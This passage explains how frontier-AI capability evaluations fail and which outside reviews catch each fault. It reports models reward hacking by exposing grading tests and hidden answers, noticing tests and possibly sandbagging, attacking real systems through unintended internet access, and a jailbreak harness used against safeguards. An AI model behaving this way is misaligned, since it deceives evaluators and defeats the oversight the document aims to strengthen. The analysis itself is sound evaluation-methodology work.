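| One full-strength test | 20 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 20 ÷ 740 = 2.7% |
| Best of five full-strength variants | 82 of 200 | 800 of 800 | 82 ÷ 882 = 9.3% |
| One weak test | 100 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 100 ÷ 820 = 12.2% |
| Best of five weak variants | 194 of 200 | 800 of 800 | 194 ÷ 994 = 19.5% |

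Officials would hear "the model passed our test" in all four cases. In the last case, hearing it would barely change the chance of danger from the 20 percent they started with.

Running five variants is good practice if the developer reports them all, and five passes out of five would be far stronger evidence than one. Knowing the number of tests also helps officials interpret missing results. If they knew that the developer had run five full-strength variants but reported only one pass, they could assume that the other four had flagged the model. The chance that the model is dangerous would then be above 99 percent, since that pattern is common for dangerous models and extremely rare for safe ones.

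Suppose officials think it equally likely that the developer ran one full-strength test or five. A reported pass then leaves a 6.3 percent chance of danger. If the developer ran only one test, the chance should be 2.7 percent, but the developer can't show that it ran only one. Dai and colleagues describe this loss of credibility.

The calculation requires a detection rate, which is hard to measure because nobody has 200 models known to be dangerous to try the test on. Officials would have to use estimates, but they can still ask the developer how often its test would miss a dangerous model and what evidence supports the answer.

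### What a second test adds

A model that passed the single weak test had a 12.2 percent chance of being dangerous. If an outside reviewer then tested the models that passed at full strength, with errors unrelated to the developer's, the reviewer would miss 10 of the 100 dangerous models and pass 648 of the 720 safe ones. A model that passed both tests would therefore have a 10 ÷ 658, or 1.5 percent, chance of being dangerous.

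If the reviewer instead repeats the developer's weak test with the same prompts and tools, and makes the same errors, the same 100 dangerous models and 720 safe ones pass again. The chance that a model that passed is dangerous stays at 12.2 percent. The repeat would help officials who doubted that the developer had reported its result truthfully, but it adds no information about the model beyond that result.

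The reviewer in both cases could be the same honest person with no ties to the developer. That person's independence protects against selective reporting if they are free to report a bad result, but it doesn't make a weak test stronger. For that, officials need independence of method, meaning a second test that would fail for different reasons from the first. The developer's own staff could build that test, but officials would then depend on the developer to disclose a bad result.

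### Can two tests be fully independent?

The 1.5 percent figure is a best case because real errors are never fully independent. Reviewers may use the same public test questions as the developer, run the model with similar software, or overlook the same line of attack.

Suppose that 25 of the 100 dangerous models that passed the developer's test did so for a reason that will also make the reviewer's test miss them. The reviewer's test misses 10 percent of the other 75, or 7.5 on average. An average of 680.5 models then pass both tests, and 32.5 of them, or 4.8 percent, are dangerous. The figure is 2.8 percent if a tenth of the 100 passed for a shared reason, and 7.8 percent if half did. The second test is useful in all these cases, but officials who assumed that the tests were fully independent would be too confident that a model that passed both was safe.

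Shared errors matter more as reviewers are added. When the tests share a quarter of the misses, a third passing result from a reviewer with the same blind spot lowers the chance of danger only from 4.8 to 4.2 percent, compared with a drop from 1.5 to 0.2 percent if errors were fully independent. After the second test, a different kind of evidence is usually more useful than another reviewer who works in the same way.

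A developer also gains less from selecting results when its variants share errors. If all five variants always gave the same answer, running all of them would give the developer no extra chances to pass, and the chance of danger after a reported pass would stay at 2.7 percent instead of rising to 9.3 percent.

The most serious error that reviewers share may come from the model itself. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats an evaluation as a game between an evaluator and an AI that may have different goals. In a well-designed test, the AI can't tell whether it is being tested or used. A model that can tell might behave well in every test and differently after release. Ten unconnected reviewers could all be wrong about such a model if it could recognise their tests. Evidence from ordinary use might reveal the problem, since it doesn't come from a staged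 test.

Officials usually can't measure how much two tests' weaknesses overlap, because two passes look the same whether or not the tests share a weakness. But they can ask the reviewer how the developer's test might have missed a dangerous model, and whether the second test would have missed it for the same reason.

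## How do developers' evaluations go wrong?

Officials can't tell from a reported pass whether the test would miss a tenth of dangerous models or half of them. The miss rate depends on how the developer built, ran and scored the test. Some faults move a score up or down by chance, while others move it in the same direction every time, which statisticians call bias.

In the invented hacking test, the model found the flag in 38 percent of 500 attempts. If the staff repeated the test many times with the same 50 tasks, luck would usually move the score by no more than about four points either way. A different set of 50 tasks could move it by up to about 13 points, because some tasks suit the model much better than others. More tasks and more attempts would shrink these errors, but even after 5,000 attempts the score would still be too low because of the tool that crashed.

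Random error can be large in real tests. METR rates models by "time horizon", the length of task that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's standard method gave about 11 hours in June 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with new tasks and software. Most of the new figures fell within the old intervals, so the intervals seem to have been about wide enough.

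Errors in either direction can bias the results if staff look for them selectively. Suppose staff check the transcripts for cheating whenever a score is alarming, but accept the score without further checks whenever it is reassuring. They will correct the scores that are too high and keep those that are too low.

The table lists the main faults. In a test of dangerous abilities, a score that is too low makes a model look safer than it is.

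| Fault | Usual effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Weak elicitation, too little time, or refusals | The model looks less capable |
| Faulty tasks or answer keys | Either way, depending on the fault |
| Cheating that the scorer misses | The model looks more capable |
| Contamination (the model has seen the answers) | The model looks more capable |
| An internet connection left open by mistake | Usually more capable, since answers may be online |
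| Evaluation awareness | The model looks less capable or better behaved |
| Testing a version other than the released one | Either way |
| The developer's own model as grader | Uncertain, with a risk of lenient marks |

### Weak elicitation

Poor prompts and missing tools nearly always lower a score. Later users have more time than the testers did, and some will find better methods.

Meta's hacking tests are the best-known case. In 2024 the company published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests for language models, and concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. In one group of tests, the model received the source code of a small program with a "buffer overflow", a flaw that lets an overlong input overwrite nearby memory. It had to reply with an input that exploited the flaw, without writing out any reasoning, running the program or trying again. OpenAI's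 GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought these conditions were unrealistically hard. They gave the same model room to reason, a tool for reading the code, a Python interpreter and a debugger that showed what the program did with each input. One attempt with these tools scored 0.71, and ten attempts scored 1.00. Twenty attempts under Meta's original conditions had scored only 0.20, so most of the gain came from the tools.

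The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Google's smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 0.26 in 20 attempts with the tools. Its score rose to 0.72 when Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it.

AI Lab Watch's 2025 analysis *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* made the case widely known, describing it as a rise from 5 to 100 percent. The retest shows that Meta's conclusion didn't follow from its scores. It doesn't show what Meta's own models could do, because it used an OpenAI model. It also doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, because, as Glazunov and Brand wrote, exercises that always contain a bug are far from real attacks, where much of the work is deciding where to look.

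A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts the developer counts. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that each take a skilled person several hours. A score of 1 matches a good human-written solution. According to AI Lab Watch, Google first reported a score of about 0.15, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, gives the new score as 0.73 and attributes the change to METR's method of calculation.

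The same card still reported the model's average performance as roughly 10 to 30 percent of a human expert's. Both figures could be accurate, because an average describes a typical attempt, while the recalculated score is closer to the best of many attempts. The higher figure seems more relevant to Google's question of whether the model could greatly speed up AI research, because a laboratory can run many attempts at once and, on most such tasks, can see which one worked.

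Two testers can also get very different results from the same model. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. AI Lab Watch pointed out that METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. That is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score, ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable. AI Lab Watch assumed that Anthropic's score was lower because its elicitation was weaker, but complained that Anthropic hadn't explained the difference.

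### Too little time, and refusals

These cases are from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since improved their methods. But newer models can work for much longer, so a limit on their time or computing budget now matters more. UK AISI tested models on simulated networks with budgets of 10 million and 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the larger budget improved performance by up to 59 percent, and that performance was still rising when the budget ran out. A score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone with ten times the money might get better performance.

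The software around the model can have a similar effect. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in long hacking exercises when the software condensed earlier work but kept the details the model still needed. A tester without that feature would have underestimated the model.

Refusals also lower scores, because a model that declines to attack a simulated network gets the same 0 as one that tries and fails. If an attacker could get around the refusal, the score would understate the danger. Developers can avoid this by giving testers a version with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

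Outsiders usually can't judge how good the elicitation was. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. The three reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025, but none did well at listing the elicitation conditions or giving examples of the test material.

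### Faulty tasks and answer keys

A test can also contain mistakes. In each task of SWE-bench Pro, a widely used benchmark, a model must change a real software project, and hidden tests check the result. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. OpenAI uses coding scores in safety decisions, so these faults could affect those decisions as well as product rankings.

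An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken. The true number may be higher, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

Some of the faults lower scores and others raise them. Some hidden tests demanded details that the instructions never mentioned, so they failed correct solutions. Some instructions left out requirements or pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour, which also lowers scores. Other tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

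Leading models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 percent to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks were broken, a model that passed 80 percent must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. The score doesn't show whether it did so by guessing unstated requirements, submitting incomplete work that the tests didn't catch, or already knowing the answers.

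In mathematics, the research organisation Epoch AI found similar flaws in its own benchmark, FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that the update addressed errors in 42 percent of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

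The errors in FrontierMath had mostly made models look worse at mathematics than they were. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the corrected benchmark showed "a significant increase in AI math capabilities". The order of the models changed little, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which drew on Epoch's posts. A wrong answer key lowers every model's score, so it matters less for ranking models than for comparing a score with a fixed threshold, where every model might be on the wrong side.

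A second group of Meta's hacking tests contained a fault that raised scores. The model had to make a program crash, and Glazunov and Brand noticed many of the programs had an easy way to crash that Meta hadn't intended. With tools and 20 attempts, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 on these tests. After Glazunov and Brand removed the easy route, it scored 0.55. Meta's published score for the model was 0.16, so weak elicitation had lowered the score by more than the shortcut had raised it. In another test, the shortcut could easily have the larger effect, and nobody could know that in advance.

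Developers look for such faults, but a light check can miss them. For its hacking tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google read at least one successful attempt from each environment, or an unsuccessful one if no attempt had succeeded. Successful attempts are a good place to look for cheating but a poor place to look for a tool that crashes, because the crashes are among the failures. In the invented test, 60 of the 310 failed attempts ended in a crash, so someone who read one failed attempt at random would have an 81 percent chance of missing the problem.

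### How to count cheating

Even when the tasks are sound, somebody has to decide what counts as success. This has become harder because models increasingly find ways to get credit without doing the work, which researchers call "reward hacking". When METR tested GPT-5.4, the raw results implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. After people reviewed the successes and threw out those that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI.

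GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
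|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of handling cheating has a drawback. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for exploiting a flaw in the test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The wording of the instructions can also change how often a model cheats.

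METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it relied partly on OpenAI's own results, even though METR's test was meant to be an outside check on OpenAI.

A developer with a 24-hour threshold could have reported this model as below it or far above it, depending on the method. Choosing the method before the test would remove the temptation to pick the convenient answer, but the method could still be wrong.

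### Contamination and open internet connections

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or close copies of them, usually because the questions are public.

OpenAI dropped the older benchmark SWE-bench Verified for this reason in February 2026. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it called the test "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. By July, OpenAI had withdrawn that recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already stopped using SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied leaked solutions from the projects' recorded history.

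Private questions help, but a developer may have privileged access to them. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it. An outsider comparing OpenAI's score with a rival's therefore has to trust that OpenAI didn't train on the problems, though its access doesn't show that it did.

Contamination, where a model has trained on the test material, makes the model look more dangerous than it is in a test of dangerous abilities. It could make the model look safer than it is in a test of behaviour, since a model that has learned the right response to one trap may still fall into a new one.

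Accidental internet access can make an evaluation's results unreliable, because the model may look up the answers or spend its time on a target unrelated to the task. In 2026, developers found that some test environments they had believed to be isolated could reach the internet. In some cases, models attacked real systems during hacking exercises, which harmed the people who ran those systems.

Keeping a test offline also limits what it can measure. Google left out two of the seven RE-Bench tasks and five of 81 hacking challenges because they needed internet access, which it disallows in these tests for security reasons.

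### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, can make the model look safer than it is in two ways. The model may behave better than usual, as a factory might on the day of an inspection, or it may deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call "sandbagging".

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. It gave the model reason to think that high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still scored 99.6 to 100 percent, so it showed little sign of holding back. But OpenAI reports that in 52 percent of these samples, the model's written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. The figure was 0 percent in comparison samples without the incentive to underperform.

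This result has at least two explanations. GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to hide its abilities, or it may have detected that Apollo was testing for sandbagging and answered correctly in order to pass. Both would produce the same scores. The written reasoning shows that the second explanation is at least possible, which someone who saw only the scores would have missed.

METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, which is one reason for concern that a successor might evade monitoring. METR was somewhat reassured that this model misbehaved openly, because that suggested OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour.

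Tests of behaviour can also exaggerate danger. To study "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer doesn't share, some researchers place models in invented situations. In one Anthropic experiment, models could read a fictional user's emails. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* found that people had often reported such results dramatically and ignored their limits. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind wrote that most papers on scheming "skip basic scientific rigor" and rely on cherry-picked results. Krier works for a developer, but José Orallo, an evaluation researcher at Cambridge, was just as critical of the field. A model that behaves badly in a contrived story may be following the story, and the test doesn't measure how often the model would behave badly in real work.

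### Testing one version and releasing another

Developers keep changing a model while others test it, and sometimes after they have released it. Google tested the March 2025 experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro against all four areas of its safety framework. It repeated only some of the hacking tests on the 6 May preview version, and the model card marks the other three areas "N/A" for that version.

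Google's argument for this relied on its "alert thresholds", which it sets well below the level it considers dangerous. The March version had reached only one of them, for help with cyberattacks. Google retested that area and found little change. The May version solved 5 of 8 easy challenges, 13 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones, compared with 6, 11 and 4 for the March version. In the other areas, Google inferred that the May version was unlikely to be dangerous because the March version had stayed below the alert thresholds.

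That is reasonable after a small update, but the update changed the model's abilities. Its score on one coding benchmark rose from 70.4 to 75.6 percent, while its score on a mathematics competition fell from 86.7 to 83.0 percent. An old result can therefore be too low or too high. It will more often be too low when developers are mainly trying to make a model more capable.

Changes to safeguards cause the same difficulty, as they did when OpenAI repaired GPT-5.5 after UK AISI's tests.

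### Developers' models as graders

Developers now use their own models to mark answers and search transcripts for cheating. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card reports that Gemini graded the model's results on one image benchmark. Google also used AI assistance to look for obvious cheating in its safety tests, and found none. People couldn't read every transcript of a large test, so without AI most of them would often go unread.

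A grader can share weaknesses with the model it grades. If both have the same misunderstanding of chemistry, the grader will mark the error as correct. A developer might also keep adjusting the grader's instructions until the results look sensible, without noticing that they look sensible because they are favourable.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro gives a rough idea of how far AI and human reviewers can differ. AI agents and the researcher supervising them found a fifth fewer broken tasks than human engineers. They differed most over tests that checked too little, which the agent review found to be the main fault in 4.1 percent of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4 percent. The agents were reviewing tasks instead of grading a model, so the gap doesn't measure favouritism. It shows that AI reviewers can be systematically more lenient than people, which OpenAI could see only because it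 had paid people to do the same work.

### From score to conclusion

A developer can run a good test, score it properly and still draw a conclusion that the score doesn't support, often because nobody has said what score would be worrying. In 2025, OpenAI argued that its models lacked dangerous hacking abilities, partly on the grounds that they could not solve enough professional-level challenges. Yet its Deep Research system solved 70 percent of them, and AI Lab Watch found no statement of what percentage would have been worrying.

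On one of OpenAI's four biological tests, o3 came close to the maximum useful score, and on the other three it matched or beat human experts. OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, but had not yet reached that point. It didn't explain how it had decided that the models fell short. Its staff may have had good reasons, for example that written tests leave out practical laboratory skills, but readers of the report could not check them.

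Vague thresholds also allow a developer to keep its conclusion when the evidence changes substantially. Gemini's score on RE-Bench rose almost fivefold when Google recalculated it. Google still concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, and its card still cited the model's "poor median performance" as evidence. The card doesn't specify what score would have changed the conclusion.

Some developers have changed the standard from one model to the next. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that it no longer thought LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, could rule out dangerous abilities, because the model's scores were already too high. For Claude 4, it reported that its models were below the threshold on the same benchmark, and AI Lab Watch noticed that Anthropic didn't mention its earlier view.

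Anthropic had also planned to count an AI research task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it reasoned that such a model could probably be improved easily. It later allowed only one try. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success on each try would have an expected score of 65 percent under the old rule and 10 percent under the new one. These changes don't prove that Anthropic was avoiding an unwelcome result, since testers also revise their methods for good reasons. But when a developer doesn't explain a change, readers can't tell whether it was made to improve the test or to avoid such a result.

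In other cases, the evidence concerns a different claim from the one the developer needs to support. Anthropic repeatedly observed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but it thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, and a less capable model could be dangerous too. For one set of three simulated attacks, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them.

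A low score on a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge is reassuring, but a high score does not show whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. Google explained that the questions cover knowledge that someone would need to cause such harm, but that this knowledge would not be enough by itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored significantly higher than earlier Gemini models on all three benchmarks in the card, so Google had to rely on experts' judgement of longer answers, which it described only in general terms.

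Longer written arguments can also have gaps. Barrett (2026) applied a formal review method to Google DeepMind's case that its model was unable to scheme, and raised important concerns.

A poorly supported conclusion may still be true. AI Lab Watch agreed that the model in the Meta case had no dangerous hacking abilities. But Meta's test would have given a much stronger model a low score too. Glazunov and Brand worried that methods like these could lead people to overlook a real breakthrough.

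## What kind of review would catch each error?

Glazunov and Brand could find the weakness in Meta's hacking tests because Meta had published the tests and anyone could pay to use GPT-4 Turbo. With a private test of an unreleased model, a reviewer can examine only what the developer supplies. The developer might provide a written argument, transcripts, access to the model itself or permission to work in its office, and each lets the reviewer catch different errors.

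The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) divides outside work by purpose. "Confirmation" means checking the developer's own assessment, either by reading its reasoning and methods or by rerunning its tests. "Robustness" means testing the same safety claim with methods the outsider chooses, including attempts to break the safeguards. "Supplementation" means giving the developer expertise or staff it lacks. A biologist who helps write a test may greatly improve it without checking the result. When a developer says outside experts contributed to its evaluations, it may mean only this kind of help.

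The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far below any dangerous threshold, and that a model near or above one might need robustness testing too. But the developer's own test usually determines how far below the threshold the model seems to be. If weak elicitation kept the score low, a model that needed robustness testing would get only confirmation.

### Reading the argument

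In the lightest form of review, the reviewer reads the developer's risk report, perhaps unredacted, and checks whether each conclusion follows from the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum lists common mistakes, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, dismissing results that don't fit, and assuming that attackers won't try simple tricks. A careful reader would notice, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4 could still be dangerous even if it is less capable than Claude Opus 4.

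The reviewer can also judge a test's design without running it. For example, the reviewer might notice that a capture-the-flag exercise rewards puzzle-solving more than real attack skills. This feedback is most useful while the developer can still change the test.

But documents describe how the staff meant the test to run, so a reader of the hypothetical developer's report would not learn about the crashes.

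Reviewers will struggle to check even the logic of a report that leaves out basic facts. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 items cover the threat the test relates to, how the developer built and scored the test, how it elicited the model's capabilities, the model's results, comparisons with people, and how the developer interpreted the results.

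Several items address faults described in the previous section. A report should name the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test and the number of runs. It should state what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether the developer decided in advance what would show its conclusion to be wrong. A similar rule for tests of the ability to do AI research would have required Google to say what RE-Bench score would have changed its conclusion. Other items cover how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed with the interpretation.

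Under the standard, a developer can also handle dangerous details by leaving them out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement about them.

STREAM measures the quality of reporting, so a clear description of a bad test could still score well. It is also too early to say how much STREAM has changed practice. The comparison in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* used three reports that developers wrote before the standard existed.

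### Recomputing scores from transcripts

A reviewer with all 500 transcripts can regrade them and apply other counting rules. This would reveal the crashes, any cheating that the scorer missed, answers that a lenient grader passed, and refusals that the staff counted as inability. The reviewer could also work out how much the crashes might matter. If all 60 crashed attempts had succeeded, the score would have been 250 of 500, exactly the developer's 50 percent threshold, so the test doesn't establish that the model is below it.

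Transcripts can't show what the model would have done with better tools or more time, and they contain nothing about runs the developer left out.

Large tests produce more transcripts than a reviewer can read, so reviewers have to sample them. If the developer marked a share *p* of the transcripts wrongly, the chance that *n* random transcripts contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, that figure must be at most 0.05, so the reviewer needs to read at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) transcripts.

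| Share of transcripts with a wrong mark | Random transcripts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A reviewer who reads 299 random transcripts and finds no errors can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent are wrong. A small test requires somewhat less reading. If five of the invented test's 500 transcripts were wrong, the reviewer would need to read 225 transcripts to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error.

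The right sample size depends on how large an error would change the decision. Raising the score from 38 percent to the 50 percent threshold would require at least 60 wrongly scored attempts, or 12 percent of the total. A reviewer who read about 24 random transcripts would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If the developer had reported 49 percent, five errors would be enough to reach the threshold, and the reviewer would need to read 225 transcripts for the same chance of finding one.

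The calculation assumes that the developer cannot choose the sample. A developer that picks the transcripts can supply 299 without a mistake even if half of the others are wrong. The reviewer should therefore get a complete list of attempts, choose attempts from it at random, and then ask for those transcripts.

This calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who notices only half would need 598 transcripts to reach the same confidence at a 1 percent error rate. An AI model can screen more transcripts than a person, but in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the AI reviewers missed faults that engineers caught.

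Errors often come in groups, so a purely random sample is inefficient. A wrong answer key for one of the 50 tasks would affect all ten attempts at it. A reviewer who read one transcript from every task would certainly see an affected attempt, whereas 50 transcripts drawn at random from the whole test would miss all ten about a third of the time. It makes sense to use both methods, since crashes can happen in any task.

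### Running the test again

Reviewers who have the model and the original settings rarely repeat the whole evaluation. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they usually focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

Rerunning an evaluation from its written instructions can reveal mistakes that a reader would miss. The written procedure may differ from what the staff did, or a small change to the prompt may alter the score. If two runs of 500 attempts on the same tasks differ by more than about six percentage points, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the reviewer would look for a cause.

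A matching score on a rerun makes a false report or a lucky run less likely, but it doesn't reveal faults that both runs share, such as the crashing tool.

### New tests and stronger elicitation

Reviewers who write their own tests can catch some problems the developer missed. New questions are the best check for contamination, because they can't have been in the model's training data. New tasks may also reveal an ability that nobody at the company thought to measure.

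The Frontier Model Forum warns that outside testers' methods vary in quality, that few people are both skilled in elicitation and expert in weapons or hacking, and that a lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much beyond the test settings. This concern applies to outsiders' tests as much as to the developer's.

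If the main worry is weak elicitation, the reviewer should keep the developer's tasks and try harder to get the model to perform well on them. This might mean a larger budget, better software or further training on examples of successful attacks. Because the tasks stay the same, the reviewer can attribute a higher score to the extra effort. Glazunov and Brand showed how large the increase can be.

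When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build software that kept their jailbreak in place throughout a long conversation and applied it to every harmful request. OpenAI concluded that a test using simpler prompts would have supported a narrower claim about the safeguards.

OpenAI now advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline in Codex. This helps reviewers who have little time. But a reviewer who uses only the developer's methods may repeat the developer's oversights, so the advice should be a starting point.

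OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success, which can change how a reader interprets a low score. The invented model succeeded in 50 of 300 attempts on its harder tasks, or one in six. If each attempt cost $40, each success would cost $240 on average. A criminal might be willing to pay that, although the average doesn't show that the model never solved some of the tasks.

Stronger elicitation can show that a developer underestimated a model's capabilities, but it can't prove that the new estimate is high enough, because someone with more time or a better idea might still get the model to perform better.

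### Checking the list of all runs

None of these methods would reveal that a developer ran five versions of a test and reported only the best. To detect that, the reviewer needs a register of every run, including abandoned ones, with its date, model version, settings and result. The reviewer can compare the register with the published report and ask about each missing entry. The register would also show whether the developer tested the version it released.

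A developer that wants to hide a run can leave it off the register, so the reviewer should compare the register with records kept for other purposes, such as computing logs. This works better for finding hidden training runs than hidden tests, because a single test uses far less computing power and is easier to overlook.

Developers can also give a simple assurance. OpenAI, for instance, told METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) puts yes-or-no statements like this at the lowest level of disclosure about internal tests. The company is responsible if its assurance is false, but the assurance gives the reviewer no way to check.

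Even a complete register lists only the tests somebody ran, so the reviewer still has to ask which other tests were needed and whether the listed ones were sound.

### Interviewing staff and reading incident records

Staff can tell reviewers things that no test record contains, such as why they changed a scoring rule, who objected to a conclusion and whether managers waited for the results. Incident records show how models behaved in ordinary work, where there were fewer signs that they were being tested. Both can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR proposes investigating incidents using transcripts, staff interviews and a study of the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour.

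Interviews work only if people speak freely. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) notes that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't reported to senior management, but may also censor themselves. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Whoever is right, reviewers will learn less from employees who think an honest answer could get them fired.

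An embedded evaluator can combine all these forms of review. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). They can trace a doubtful score to its transcript and then to the person who ran the test. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists customer data, exchanges with lawyers and model architecture as exceptions to this access, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture details when there is a strong reason.

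METR is the only reviewer with this much access to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-tier system in which groups such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio conduct narrow reviews at the lowest tier.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. The same problem arises with transcripts, since a team with permission to read them all may not do so. An embedded team can reduce the problem by sampling at random and concentrating on results that affected a release decision, but six people will still leave much unread.

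### Which review finds which fault

In the table, "yes" means a form of review is well suited to finding the error, and "some" means it may find some cases or give grounds for suspicion. These ratings are judgements based on how each method works, since nobody has measured how often reviewers succeed. They assume the developer's records are genuine.

| Fault | Argument | Transcripts | Replication | New tests | Stronger elicitation | List of runs | Staff and incidents |
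|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion doesn't follow from the score | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Some |
| Weak elicitation or too little time | Some | Some | No | Some | Yes | No | Some |
| Crashed tools, faulty tasks or answer keys | No | Yes | Some | No | Some | No | Some |
| Missed cheating or lenient marking | No | Yes | Some | No | No | No | Some |
| Contamination | No | Some | No | Yes | No | No | Some |
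| Internet connection left open | No | Yes | Some | No | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation awareness | No | Some | No | Some | Some | No | Some |
| Released version differs from tested version | Some | No | Some | No | No | Yes | Some |
| Unreported runs | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Some |

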